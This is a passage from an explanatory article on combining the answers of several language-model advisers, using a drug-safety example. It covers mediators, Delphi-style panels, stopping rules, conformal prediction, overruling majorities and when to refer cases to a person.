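On average across all the arrangements, keeping the rarest facts was no better than keeping random facts (64.0% versus 64.5% with Qwen2.5 7B). HiddenBench can't reveal this weakness because its private facts always point to the right answer.

The final decision-maker also gave more weight to facts labelled as coming from many agents, even though the experimenters had given everyone the same sentence. Removing the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points in ordinary hidden profiles when the decision-maker had all the facts. But it lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 points when the widely held facts were the useful ones. A better label would show whether several advisers had found a fact independently or had all read it in the same document.

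### When one adviser can have all the documents

If someone can gather the documents beforehand, giving them all to one adviser is usually simpler than arranging a discussion, and it was more accurate in every hidden-profile comparison above. The doctor can still give the full set to several advisers and take a vote.

A model may overlook information in a long input. Chu and Shen gave Qwen3.5 27B a compressed table of 1,024 entries and asked for one of them. It found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when it was allowed to reason at greater length. It also found the right entry in all 25 when one agent told another which entry it needed and received only that entry.

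Asking first is most useful when one adviser knows what it needs, another holds a large store of information, and messages must be short. With smaller tables and a limit of 64 tokens, asking first gave the right answer in all 100 cases, compared with 74 when the adviser holding the table sent as many entries as would fit. Writing the table more compactly removed the advantage, so the gain came from saving space. The method also depends on advisers asking the question, which the smaller model Gemma-4-E4B left out in 32 of 50 exchanges.

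Forecasting may be an exception to the rule of giving one adviser all the information. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.4 mini forecast 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with up to 30 documents for each question. In the main version, all three copies received the most relevant half of the documents, and each received a separate share of the rest.

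| Method | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, all documents, direct answer | 66.7% | 0.201 |
| One adviser, all documents, step-by-step reasoning | 69.9% | 0.216 |
| Three advisers, all documents, one exchange with reasons | 75.7% | 0.193 |
| Three advisers, divided documents, one exchange with reasons | 77.9% | 0.178 |
| Three advisers, divided documents, one exchange of numbers only | 70.4% | 0.211 |

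The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Dividing the documents raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, or about eight questions, which could be chance. Exchanging reasons as well as numbers raised it by 7.5 points, or about 28 questions, so the evidence is stronger for sharing reasons than for deliberately dividing documents. News about a future event seldom contains one fact that settles the question, so several readings of the same news may be more useful than they are in a hidden profile.

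Advisers need to exchange what they know when they hold different facts that nobody can collect in advance and that their probabilities don't convey. For example, a hospital may be unable to send a patient's records to every outside service, or an adviser may discover a fact only while working on the question. The advisers should then state their evidence before they recommend anything. In the drug case, this exchange may be unnecessary, because the doctor can probably attach the laboratory result to the question before any of the five advisers answers.

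## How does an adaptive mediator run the exchange?

If nobody attaches the laboratory result to the question, the panel has to discover that D holds it. An adaptive mediator can look for such facts by running the exchange as a loop:

1. Collect every adviser's answer, probability and reasons before any adviser sees another's.
2. Measure how far the answers differ and which advisers account for most of the difference.
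3. Work out the cause: chance, different facts, different readings of the question, or different values.
4. Choose the next exchange to suit the cause, including whom to ask and what to show the others.
5. Add the new evidence and the revised answers to the record, then return to step 2 or stop.

None of the systems described below carries out all five steps in full, and the third is usually the weakest.

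In the drug case, D's sealed probability is the outlier, so the mediator asks D the same question a few more times. If D keeps answering "unsafe", its answer is unlikely to be due to chance. The mediator then compares the advisers' reasons and finds that D relies on a document no other adviser mentions. It asks only D which finding supports its answer and which document contains that finding, and D returns the laboratory report.

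The mediator passes the report to A, B, C and E without saying who supplied it or how the panel has voted. It asks each adviser for a new probability and which step in its reasoning changed. If the finding again gives odds of 7.4 to 1 for "unsafe", an adviser that weighs it correctly divides its odds on "safe" by 7.4.

| Adviser | Sealed probability of "safe" | After reading the report |
|---|---|---|
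| A | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.08 |

All five advisers now favour "unsafe", but according to the record, four of them moved because of one document. The doctor should check that document, since the five votes are no longer independent. Hiding the names and the vote count prevents A from simply deferring to a majority or a title, but it also prevents A from considering D's track record.

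The mediator can also tell advisers how to read what it sends them. The prompt in *Group Perspective Matters* has each adviser derive the key steps again before it looks at its peers' responses. The adviser may then consider an objection only if it identifies a specific step where a number, formula or factual claim is wrong. This rule suits mathematics better than the drug case, where A's reasoning may lack a fact without containing a wrong step. A mediator would also need to let advisers consider new evidence.

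A mediator has to act while the advisers still disagree, because it needs disagreement to work on. In the panels studied in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), every wrong decision was unanimous by the third round of debate. A ballot designed to verify the answers corrected errors when held before the debate but had no effect afterwards. If the five advisers had talked freely first and D had adopted the others' answer, the mediator would have found no outlier to question.

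Simpler mediators leave out the diagnosis. *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes a council in which several models vote on how to classify a piece of online text about science. If too few agree, a chairperson model summarises the discussion and suggests what to focus on, and every member replies and votes again. The chairperson can direct attention to a disputed point, but each member still sees what all the others say.

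### Delphi

Human experts have used a similar procedure, the Delphi method, since the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described it in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). In a Delphi study, as Lorenz and Fritz summarise it in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), experts read the same briefing and separately write down estimates with their reasons. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of where the experts agree, where they disagree and what the outliers argue. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates converge.

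In a Delphi study, anonymity prevents a senior expert's title from influencing the others, and controlled feedback means the experts don't have to read a long transcript dominated by whoever writes most. Repeated private estimates let experts change their minds without embarrassment, which matters less for language models. But a Delphi summary usually includes statistics such as the average estimate, so experts can still see what the majority thinks and move towards it. The mediator in the drug case withholds more than a Delphi facilitator would.

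Delphi is slow and expensive when the panelists are people. A three-round study typically takes three to four months. The risk assessment of five American nuclear power plants that regulators published in 1990 involved several hundred experts and took multiple years.

### A Delphi panel of language models

In Scalable Delphi, language models play both the experts and the mediator. For questions about cybersecurity, Lorenz and Fritz gave five copies of one model different roles, such as malware analyst, threat intelligence analyst and compliance officer. After each round, the mediator writes a summary with statistics, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement and disagreement, without attributing anything to a particular expert.

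To test calibration, Lorenz and Fritz used published success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one success rate at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. The correlation between estimates and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98 for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the other agents' mean success rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When they also hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations within a task fell to between −0.40 and 0.30, so the panels' estimates relied heavily on prior knowledge of particular AI models.

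These tests used only one round. They show that pooling the estimates of five role-playing copies works well on such questions, but not whether the mediator adds anything. The ranges the panelists considered plausible were also too narrow, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

The comparisons with human experts did use two rounds. In the first comparison, experts estimated how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with help from AI models of five levels of ability. Two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first human panel by 5.0 points and Claude's by 12.8. In a replication of a study on ice sheets and sea levels, the two AI panels' median estimate for 2050 under strong warming was about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. Human estimates are uncertain,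 so closeness to them is weaker evidence than the benchmark tests.

In the third comparison, on ransomware, two rounds with a mediator did not correct a misreading of the question. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The question was about the size of the payment, but four of the five panelists in each AI panel started from the product of the two numbers, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the panelists' reasons, and after they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. A mediator that looks only for disagreement will miss an ambiguous question that nearly all the panelists misread in the same way.

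Mediation also made the panels look more certain. During the exchange, the gap between ransomware estimates from different roles on the same model shrank from 2.4 points to 0.5. The gap between estimates from the same role on different models fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4, because each panel ran on a single model and had no contact with the other panels. The final spread within a panel is therefore a poor guide to how wrong the panel may be. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and the differences between models.

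### How Consilience chooses its next move

Delphi gives every expert the same summary and asks everyone to respond. Consilience, which Babu and colleagues published in August 2026, decides after each message who should speak next and what to ask. It summarises the discussion in six numbers.

| Quantity | How Consilience measures it |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Entropy of the average belief, scaled so that an even split scores 1 |
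| Disagreement | Average distance of each adviser's belief from the group's average |
| Repetition | Word overlap with earlier messages, and a model's rating |
| New evidence | A model's rating of whether the last message added a relevant fact |
| Length | Words in the transcript, divided by 1,000 |
| Premature agreement | Above zero only if the average belief passes 0.70 in an early round without much new evidence |

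The loss is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the weights fixed beforehand. New evidence lowers the loss, and the other five quantities raise it. For the five sealed probabilities in the drug case, uncertainty is 0.99, and D accounts for about 60% of the disagreement.

The mediator sends challenges and requests to clarify to the adviser farthest from the average. It sends requests for a new fact to the adviser that has spoken least, on the assumption that this adviser is the most likely to have facts it hasn't shared. The fourth move, "routing", asks the same adviser for concise evidence. Babu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the move: fixed rules, a small neural network, a language model that reads the transcript, and the same language model with a fifth option, to end the discussion and vote.

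Calibration then limits the choice of move. The program tries each of the four moves on a copy of the current transcript and calculates the resulting loss. A move's regret is its loss minus the lowest of the four losses. Suppose the losses are 0.50 after a challenge, 0.42 after a request to clarify, 0.40 after a request for a new fact and 0.47 after routing. The regret is then 0.02 for asking D to clarify and 0.10 for a challenge.

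To decide how much regret is acceptable, Babu and colleagues first run the mediator on separate calibration tasks and record the regret of every move it proposes. For each round, they sort the n recorded values and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate they accept. With 20 calibration tasks and α = 0.1, this is the 19th smallest. If that value is 0.06, the mediator may ask D to clarify, but if it proposes a challenge, the program substitutes the best move available.

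This method, conformal prediction, guarantees that the mediator's proposal will stay within the threshold with a probability of at least 1 − α, provided the new task is similar enough to the calibration tasks that shuffling their order would not change the statistics. The guarantee applies to each round separately, not to a whole discussion.

It also covers only the loss, which can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty is 0.47 and disagreement is zero whether all five advisers put 0.9 on "safe" or all five put 0.9 on "unsafe". The penalty for premature agreement offers some protection, but on a question with two options it applies only before the fourth round. Babu and colleagues acknowledge that low regret doesn't make the final answer correct.

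The program must try every move to find the regret of the one proposed, and by then it could simply pick the best move. Across the 12 models for which Babu and colleagues report both versions, the rule-based mediator averaged 83.0% with calibration and 82.4% without it, while the language-model mediator averaged 80.2% with calibration and 79.6% without it. The scores with calibration appear to cover only 45 of the 65 tasks, so even these small differences may not be real.

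### What Consilience gained, and why

Babu and colleagues tested Consilience on HiddenBench, the set of hidden profiles, and on travel-planning tasks they generated themselves. In the travel tasks, each adviser knows one traveller's preferences and the group chooses among four plans. These are the results without the calibration step:

| Method | HiddenBench, 15 models | Travel planning, 12 models |
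|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 8.3% | 25.4% |
| Advisers speak in fixed turns | 28.5% | 49.8% |
| Every adviser has all the facts, no discussion | 73.1% | 36.6% |
| Mediator with fixed rules | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| Mediator with a small neural network | 78.5% | 50.7% |
| Language model as mediator | 81.6% | 61.5% |
| Language model that can also end the discussion | 81.5% | 66.8% |

The language model without calibration is the closest thing in the study to a free orchestrator, although it could choose only among the four moves and could not choose who spoke. It did slightly worse than the fixed rules on both sets. The neural network needed little training. After training on five HiddenBench tasks, it reached 73% on the other 60, compared with 77% when it had trained on all of them.

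The gain over fixed turns is very large, but adaptive control may not be the main reason. Every message Consilience sends to an adviser includes an instruction to share relevant evidence and to say clearly if that evidence rules out an option. The scores for fixed turns come from the original benchmark, which probably lacked this instruction. The fixed schedule that made agents state their facts recovered most of the loss on HiddenBench tasks without a mediator. A fair test would give the same instruction to advisers that speak in fixed turns.

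The ablations support the same conclusion. When Babu and colleagues held the move fixed and changed only who spoke, their routing rule lowered the loss by 0.008 on average and turn-taking lowered it by 0.002, though turn-taking had slightly lower regret. Always choosing the adviser that disagreed most raised the loss by 0.12, so a mediator that keeps returning to D would do worse than one that gives each adviser a turn.

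The exact choice of move also seems to matter less than one might expect. With Qwen3-8B, two of the mediators were right 91.1% and 86.7% of the time when they chose their own moves, and both were still right 82.8% of the time when moves were picked at random from those that calibration allowed. The other two, which ended the discussion after three to five rounds on average instead of nearly ten, fell to about 64%.

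The effect of removing a single move varied by move and by mediator. The language model that could end the discussion scored 13.8 points lower without the routing move and 12.3 points lower without the request for new facts. The other three mediators each scored 1.5 points lower, or one task out of 65, without the challenge. Removing the request to clarify made no difference on average, although the rules would select it for D. Any request for facts would probably have brought out D's laboratory result too.

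### How mediators fail

In most of these experiments, the language-model mediator was the same model as the advisers, and it also judged whether each message contained new evidence. A model that lacks the information that the kidneys remove one of the drugs could rate D's message as irrelevant, for the same reason that A, B and C missed the issue. A stronger mediator may help. When Babu and colleagues replaced an 8-billion-parameter mediator with a 32-billion-parameter one for a mixed group of four models, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 89.7%, a gain of three tasks out of 58.

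A mediator that also picks the final answer can discard the right one. *Meta-Moderator* measured this with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B as advisers and a third as moderator. For each test of 500 questions, the table shows how often the right answer came up in the discussion and how often the moderator then chose a wrong one.

| Test | Untrained: right answer came up | Untrained: moderator rejected it | Trained: right answer came up | Trained: moderator rejected it |
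|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 432 | 33 | 431 | 12 |
| StrategyQA | 386 | 42 | 369 | 9 |
| MMLU | 385 | 77 | 351 | 15 |

On MMLU, the untrained moderator lost one right answer in five, and its final accuracy of 61.6% was no better than the 61.8% from a vote after the discussion. Training rewarded the moderator for stopping when a right answer was present and for choosing it. After training, it lost 62 fewer right answers on MMLU, but the right answer came up on 34 fewer questions, perhaps because the moderator stopped sooner. Overall, it answered 28 more questions correctly, a gain of 5.6 points. A vote between two advisers is a weak baseline because it can't settle disagreements. With three advisers, the trained moderator beat the vote by 3.2 points.

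Letting one model make the final decision is especially risky if that model is weak. In *AgentCDM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had groups of advisers answer MMLU questions separately and compared a plurality vote with a single decider that read all the answers and analyses.

| Model | One adviser | Plurality vote | Single decider | Decider with a structured method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.4% | 59.9% | 50.9% | 61.2% |
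| Llama 3 8B | 66.0% | 66.5% | 65.2% | 68.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 67.0% | 67.7% | 70.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2 72B | 68.7% | 68.6% | 72.1% | 76.2% |

With Mistral, the decider was nine points worse than the vote and also worse than one adviser alone. With GLM and Qwen, it beat both. In the structured method, which comes from intelligence analysis, the decider lists the competing answers, checks each piece of evidence against every answer, and favours the answer with the least evidence against it. This should help D, because one solid laboratory result counts against "safe" however many advisers support that answer. All of these models are old, and a current frontier model may need less guidance.

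An argument's tone can also sway deciders, as it did when Mao and colleagues' arbiter sided with advocates who argued confidently for a hazard. A mediator could rewrite all the arguments in the same neutral style, but the panel would then depend on the mediator's summary.

Summaries tend to represent minority opinions less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summaries of public opinion. For two questions, 1,000 Americans each gave an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from what most people believed. A trained scoring model then rated from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. All 18 models scored lower on minority opinions, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. Scores for randomly chosen groups of opinions differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

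These gaps are small, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48). Five advisers are also much easier to summarise than a thousand people. But an average can hide the complete loss of a single fact, which is what would matter in the drug case, so it is safer for the mediator to forward D's laboratory report word for word.

A mediator that presses for agreement can also make the final verdict less accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared four ways of combining the verdicts of small AI judges after they had followed a debate. Having the judges deliberate until they reached consensus was significantly less accurate than the other three methods. The mediator should therefore collect the final answers separately, as Consilience does.

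All of these failures are more serious when every message passes through the mediator, because it is then the centre of a star network. If the sealed first answers are kept outside the mediator's control, the doctor can compare them with the result. If the advisers first voted three to two for "safe" but the result is "unsafe", the record should list the evidence that led to the change.

### Pooling, discussion and mediation side by side

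No trial seems to have compared pooling, open discussion and mediation on the same questions with equal computation. Babu and colleagues come closest. They ran all three on the same tasks, but with very different amounts of computation. A vote among four advisers takes four calls. With the calibration step, Consilience takes about 20 calls a turn, or roughly 190 for a discussion of nine or ten turns. Without that step, the discussion takes close to 50 calls.

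More votes would not have closed the gap on HiddenBench, where the facts are divided among the advisers. The mediator still needs to be compared there with an open discussion that has as many calls and the same instruction to share evidence. On ordinary questions, where every adviser has the same facts, repeated independent answers are harder to beat than open discussion.

Several studies have compared open discussion with voting at an equal number of model calls. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and compared a three-round discussion among three advisers to a vote over nine independent answers. Discussion beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU, but it had no advantage over the nine votes. Nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange. In *MADIAVE* (2025), which used GPT-4o to infer unstated attributes of products, discussion scored slightly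 higher than a vote, 87.9% against 86.7%, with ten calls each.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reviews further comparisons of this kind, most of which found no reliable advantage for debate. In one, debate scored 1.3 points higher than repeated answers at equal computation, a difference within the margin of uncertainty. The same study found that every arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model scored below one call to the 70-billion-parameter model of the same family. Someone with a fixed budget should therefore also consider a better adviser.

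Panels of different models may be an exception. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in four studies. It reports that deliberation improved on aggregation alone, as long as the models came from different families. This agrees with Schneider and Schramm's forecasting results.

The nearest evidence on mediation for ordinary questions is *Meta-Moderator*'s comparison of a moderated discussion with a single adviser that reasons step by step. Two Llama advisers with a trained moderator scored 83.8% on GSM8K and 67.2% on MMLU, while the single adviser scored 83.4% and 62.6%. The discussion used several times as many calls, and the study did not test whether a vote over that many independent answers would have scored as well.

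## When should the protocol stop, overrule the majority or refer the case to a person?

A mediated exchange, like an open discussion, needs a rule for when to end. Stopping when the advisers agree is risky, because discussion often leads them to agree on a wrong answer, and the protocol would then return that answer without referring the case to a person.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, counted how often models end up agreeing on a wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answered 4,158 questions from eight fields of MMLU-Pro and then discussed them for three rounds. Their first answers differed on 1,963 questions. All three models gave the same wrong answer on 14.2% of these after one round, 21.1% after two and 23.9% (469 questions) after three. They also ended with the same wrong answer on 117 questions where they had agreed from the start,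 for a total of 586.

In this study, discussion was more accurate than a vote on the first answers, by margins ranging from 0.8 points in psychology to 12.4 points in engineering. Much of that gain may come from the extra rounds of thinking. When DeepSeek-R1 reviewed its own answers for the same number of rounds, it came within 2.5 points of the panel in every field.

### Waiting for agreement to last

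A stricter rule ends the discussion only after the agreement has lasted. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, use three advisers by default and stop when two of them have given the same answer for two rounds in a row. In their example, the right answer is 13, but the first answers are 17, 17 and 13, so a protocol that stopped at the first majority would return 17. Under the two-round rule, the discussion continues, and one adviser finds a mistake in its arithmetic and switches to 13. The majority is now for 13, and the discussion ends if that majority holds in the next round.

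On GSM8K, accuracy was 85% when the rule required one round of agreement and about 98% when it required two. Requiring three or four rounds didn't improve accuracy further, and four took twice as long as one. The rule also saves time because it doesn't wait for the slowest adviser once enough others agree. With GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a GSM8K question took 8 seconds on average, compared with 49 for a discussion that waited for every adviser.

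Ruan and colleagues prove that answers never get worse from one round to the next, but the proof assumes that an adviser who reads several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Their test contradicts this assumption. DeepSeek-R1 solved 70% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and Llama 3.1 8B then read its solutions. Llama's accuracy rose from 3% to 54%, but the assumption requires at least 70%. Llama must sometimes have read a correct solution and still given a wrong answer.

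The rule therefore screens out short-lived majorities but not lasting mistakes. In the drug case, once D has given in and all five advisers answer "safe", they will probably give the same answer in the next round.

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* replaces the fixed count with a statistical test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each round, the judge model scores the advisers' agreement. The designer has already estimated, from sample debates, how likely each score is when the advisers have usefully converged and when they have not. The program adds the logarithm of the ratio between these two likelihoods to a running total. With a target of 5% for both kinds of error, it stops the debate when the total reaches 2.94 or −2.94, since log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.

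The advisers in this test were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On GSM8K, the discussion stopped after 1.01 rounds on average and was right 97.0% of the time with about 4 model calls, compared with 99.0% for a fixed five rounds with 15 calls. On MMLU, the judge gave similar scores to agreement on right and wrong answers, so the total hardly changed and 99.5% of the discussions ran to the limit of eight rounds. They used about twice as many model calls as five rounds and were about equally accurate. Forty calibration questions were enough to show that agreement on MMLU was almost no guide to whether the answer was right.

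### Acting only when one answer is left

Wang and colleagues let the protocol answer by itself only when the advisers' probabilities rule out every option but one. They use conformal prediction, the same technique that limits the mediator's moves in Consilience, and apply it to the answers:

1. Ask each adviser for a probability for every option, and average these probabilities.
2. Do the same for a set of calibration questions whose right answers are known. For each, record a score of 1 minus the pooled probability of the right answer.
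3. Sort these scores and set the threshold by the same rank rule as in Consilience.
4. For a new question, keep every option whose own score (1 minus its pooled probability) is no higher than the threshold.
5. If one option is left, return it. If several are left, refer the case to a person along with the list. If none is left, refer it for a full review.

With 99 calibration questions and an error level of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that score is 0.88, every option with a pooled probability of at least 0.12 stays. The five sealed estimates in the drug case average 0.55 for "safe" and 0.45 for "unsafe". Both are above 0.12, so both options stay and the case goes to the doctor.

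The guarantee holds because, if the new question is of the same kind as the other 99, its right answer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of 100. The score is therefore no higher than the threshold 95% of the time, which keeps the right answer on the list. This is true however badly the advisers judge their own confidence, though poor estimates make the lists longer. The number of calibration questions also limits how low the designer can usefully set the error level. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) notes that, with n calibration questions, every option stays if the error level is below 1/(n + 1), so a level of 5% needs at least 19 calibration questions and 1% needs at least 99.

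The table shows the results at the 5% level. The accuracy columns cover questions that each rule settled before the last round. The two columns on the right show which unanimous answers the method would have flagged after that round.

| Field | Accuracy, stop at agreement | Accuracy, stop at one remaining answer | Referred by the second rule | Wrong unanimous answers flagged | Right unanimous answers flagged |
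|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 82.6% | 95.5% | 47.4% | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Law | 67.9% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Chemistry | 90.0% | 96.8% | 21.2% | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Physics | 90.9% | 95.7% | 12.8% | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 94.9% | 94.6% | 1.8% | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Economics | 87.9% | 93.9% | 26.1% | 62.0% | 26.5% |
| Health | 84.8% | 93.0% | 65.8% | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Psychology | 83.7% | 94.7% | 45.9% | 91.2% | 43.3% |

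Across all eight fields, the method flagged 480 of the 586 wrong unanimous answers (81.9%) and 31.9% of the right ones. It referred about 37% of all questions. Wang and colleagues point out that accuracy is higher because the method declines to answer the harder questions. In law, it referred nearly everything, so its 90% accuracy is based on only about 30 questions. In mathematics, it missed 31 of the 35 wrong unanimous answers because the panel was almost as confident in them as in the right ones.

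Much simpler rules catch about as many errors as the conformal method. Returning an answer only if its pooled probability was at least 0.95 flagged 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and 26.8% of the right ones. The counts also imply that referring every question on which the first answers differed would have caught 80% of the wrong unanimous answers, but would also have referred about 40% of the right ones. That rule needs only a record of the first answers, without probabilities or calibration. The conformal method adds the guarantee and the list of remaining options, though the list is of little use on a question with two options.

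Discussion also makes a very strict error level harder to use. At 1%, the average list grew over the three rounds in all eight fields, and in psychology it went from 6.0 of the ten options to 8.7. When a panel agrees on a wrong answer, the pooled probability of the right one falls almost to zero. At the 1% level, such cases set the threshold, so almost every option stays on the list.

### What the guarantee leaves out

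The guarantee is an average over all questions, including those the protocol refers to a person, but the doctor needs to know how often the answers it doesn't refer are right. Suppose the method handles 1,000 questions at the 5% level and narrows 400 of them to a single answer. It may miss the right answer on 50 questions, and all 50 could be among those 400. Only 350 of the 400 would then be right, or 87.5%. The lists for the other 600 would all contain the right answer, but a person decides those cases anyway. In most fields, Wang and colleagues' single answers did much better than this worst case, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

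The guarantee also does not hold for each kind of question separately. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns that results may exceed the target on easy questions and fall short on hard ones, and that an exact guarantee for each question is impossible without strong assumptions.

As in Consilience, the guarantee holds for each round separately, so stopping early weakens it further. If the protocol runs up to four rounds and stops as soon as one answer is left, the right answer could be dropped in any of them. At a 5% risk per round, the total risk could reach 20%. Allowing only 1.25% per round would bring the total back to 5%, but the lists would be longer and the protocol would refer more cases to a person.

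A more useful target is the error rate among the answers the protocol actually gives. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues for a target of this kind, and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets out to control it directly. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that any such method must withhold:

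minimum share withheld = (error rate − target) / (1 − target)

If a panel is wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions and the target error rate is 5%, it must withhold at least 0.15/0.95 = 15.8% of its answers. Withholding 158 wrong answers leaves 42 errors among 842 answers, which is 5%. Only a perfect detector could withhold so few, because a real one also withholds right answers. In Wang and colleagues' results, 14.6% of all unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 4.3% of those the method did not flag. The method flagged 39% of the unanimous answers to reach that lower rate, while a perfect detector would have needed to flag only 11%.

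All these guarantees fail when the new questions differ from the calibration questions. For example, a hospital might calibrate on questions about otherwise healthy adults and then use the threshold for patients with weak kidneys. Kotte tested such changes with single open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each threshold was set on one dataset and used on another where the model's overall error rate was above the target. In 14 of 16 transfers, the answers that passed the threshold still had an error rate above the target. Adjusting the threshold after each case did not solve the problem in these transfers, although it helped when the questions changed gradually. A monitor that received the right answer to every case detected the problem and approved none of the 16 transfers. A hospital would need to keep checking a sample of cases to notice such a change.

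### When to overrule a majority

If the advisers still disagree when the discussion ends, the protocol can side with the minority. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a program can tell when to do so. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six tests and discussed them for two rounds. A majority vote after the discussion was right on 74.3% of the questions. The models split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of these. Siding with the minority on only those 175 questions would have raised accuracy to 84.3%.

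The program uses 22 features of each debate. Ten describe how the advisers argued, such as whether the minority kept its answer throughout, which side introduced new arguments, and how often other advisers endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the votes, including how many different answers the panel started with. The last eight come from GPT-4o, which scores each side's reasoning without knowing the right answer and counts the advisers that switched without giving a substantive reason. A classifier made of many small decision trees turns these features into a probability that the minority is right, and the program overturns the majority if that probability is high enough.

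The classifier relied most on the endorsements. He and colleagues argue that this is because a majority is less trustworthy when the minority's reasoning receives nearly as much support as the majority's. In the drug case, D would look like a correct minority if it kept its answer and brought in the laboratory result while A, B and C only repeated one another.

| Rule | Right minorities recovered | Right majorities overturned | Change in accuracy |
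|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Always follow the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |

The classifier raised accuracy to 76.0%, closing about a sixth of the gap to the ceiling. It sided with fewer correct minorities than GPT-4o did but overturned far fewer correct majorities. It worked best on GSM8K, where all 11 of its reversals were right, perhaps because it is easy to see in a debate about arithmetic who found the mistake. It made only one reversal on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

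Even this modest gain is probably an overestimate, because He and colleagues chose a separate probability threshold for each test using the same predictions on which they measured the gain. With the best single threshold for all six tests, the gain would have been 1.1 points, but they also chose that threshold with hindsight.

### How costs change the decision

These figures count every error equally, but a wrong "safe" is worse than a wrong "unsafe". Suppose it is ten times as bad, and let p be the probability that the drug combination is unsafe. The expected harm is 10p for answering "safe" and 1 − p for answering "unsafe", so "unsafe" is the better answer whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. In He and colleagues' debates, the minority was right in 25.5% of the splits. If that rate held for drug questions, following every minority that says "unsafe" would be better than waiting for a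 classifier's approval.

The protocol's third choice is to refer the case to a person, which it should do whenever both answers have a higher expected loss than a review. This rule goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. If a review counts as a loss of 0.3 on the same scale and the reviewer is always right, the protocol should refer the case when p is between 3% and 70%, because both answers then have an expected loss above 0.3.

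The sealed estimates in the drug case put p at 0.45, so the doctor should review the case. The doctor should also review a case if the panel puts "safe" at 0.90, even if the panel is unanimous. The calculation is only as good as the probability, which should come from checked cases of the same kind. The advisers' own average may be much too confident after a discussion.

### Errors that all advisers share from the start

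No rule based on disagreement can catch an error that every adviser makes from the start. Suppose all five advisers say "safe" about two drug combinations, and only one combination is safe. Such a rule receives the same input in both cases, so it must accept both answers or refer both.

In Wang and colleagues' study, the models agreed from the start on 2,195 questions, and 117 of these ended in a wrong unanimous answer. A protocol that relied on disagreement alone would have to refer all 2,195 to catch those 117. It already refers the disputed questions, so a person would end up answering everything. Confidence helps a little when advisers are less sure of a shared error than of a right answer. The conformal method flagged 480 wrong unanimous answers, and the disputed questions produced only 469 such errors in total, so it caught at least 11 of the 117. In He and colleagues' debates, neither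 the majority nor the minority had the right answer on 15.7% of the questions, so choosing between them could not have helped.

A longer discussion or a better threshold won't supply information that all the advisers lack, such as a laboratory result none of them has seen. The hospital can decide in advance to refer certain answers to a person however many advisers agree, such as every "safe" for a patient with weak kidneys. It can also have a pharmacist check a random sample of unanimous answers. If the pharmacist finds no errors in 100 of them, the error rate among unanimous answers is probably below 3%, because at a rate of 3% or higher the chance of finding none would be less than 5%. The sample will miss most individual errors, but it estimates how often the panel is wrong when there is no disagreement to signal a mistake.

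## What risk is left for the people and institutions that rely on the answer?

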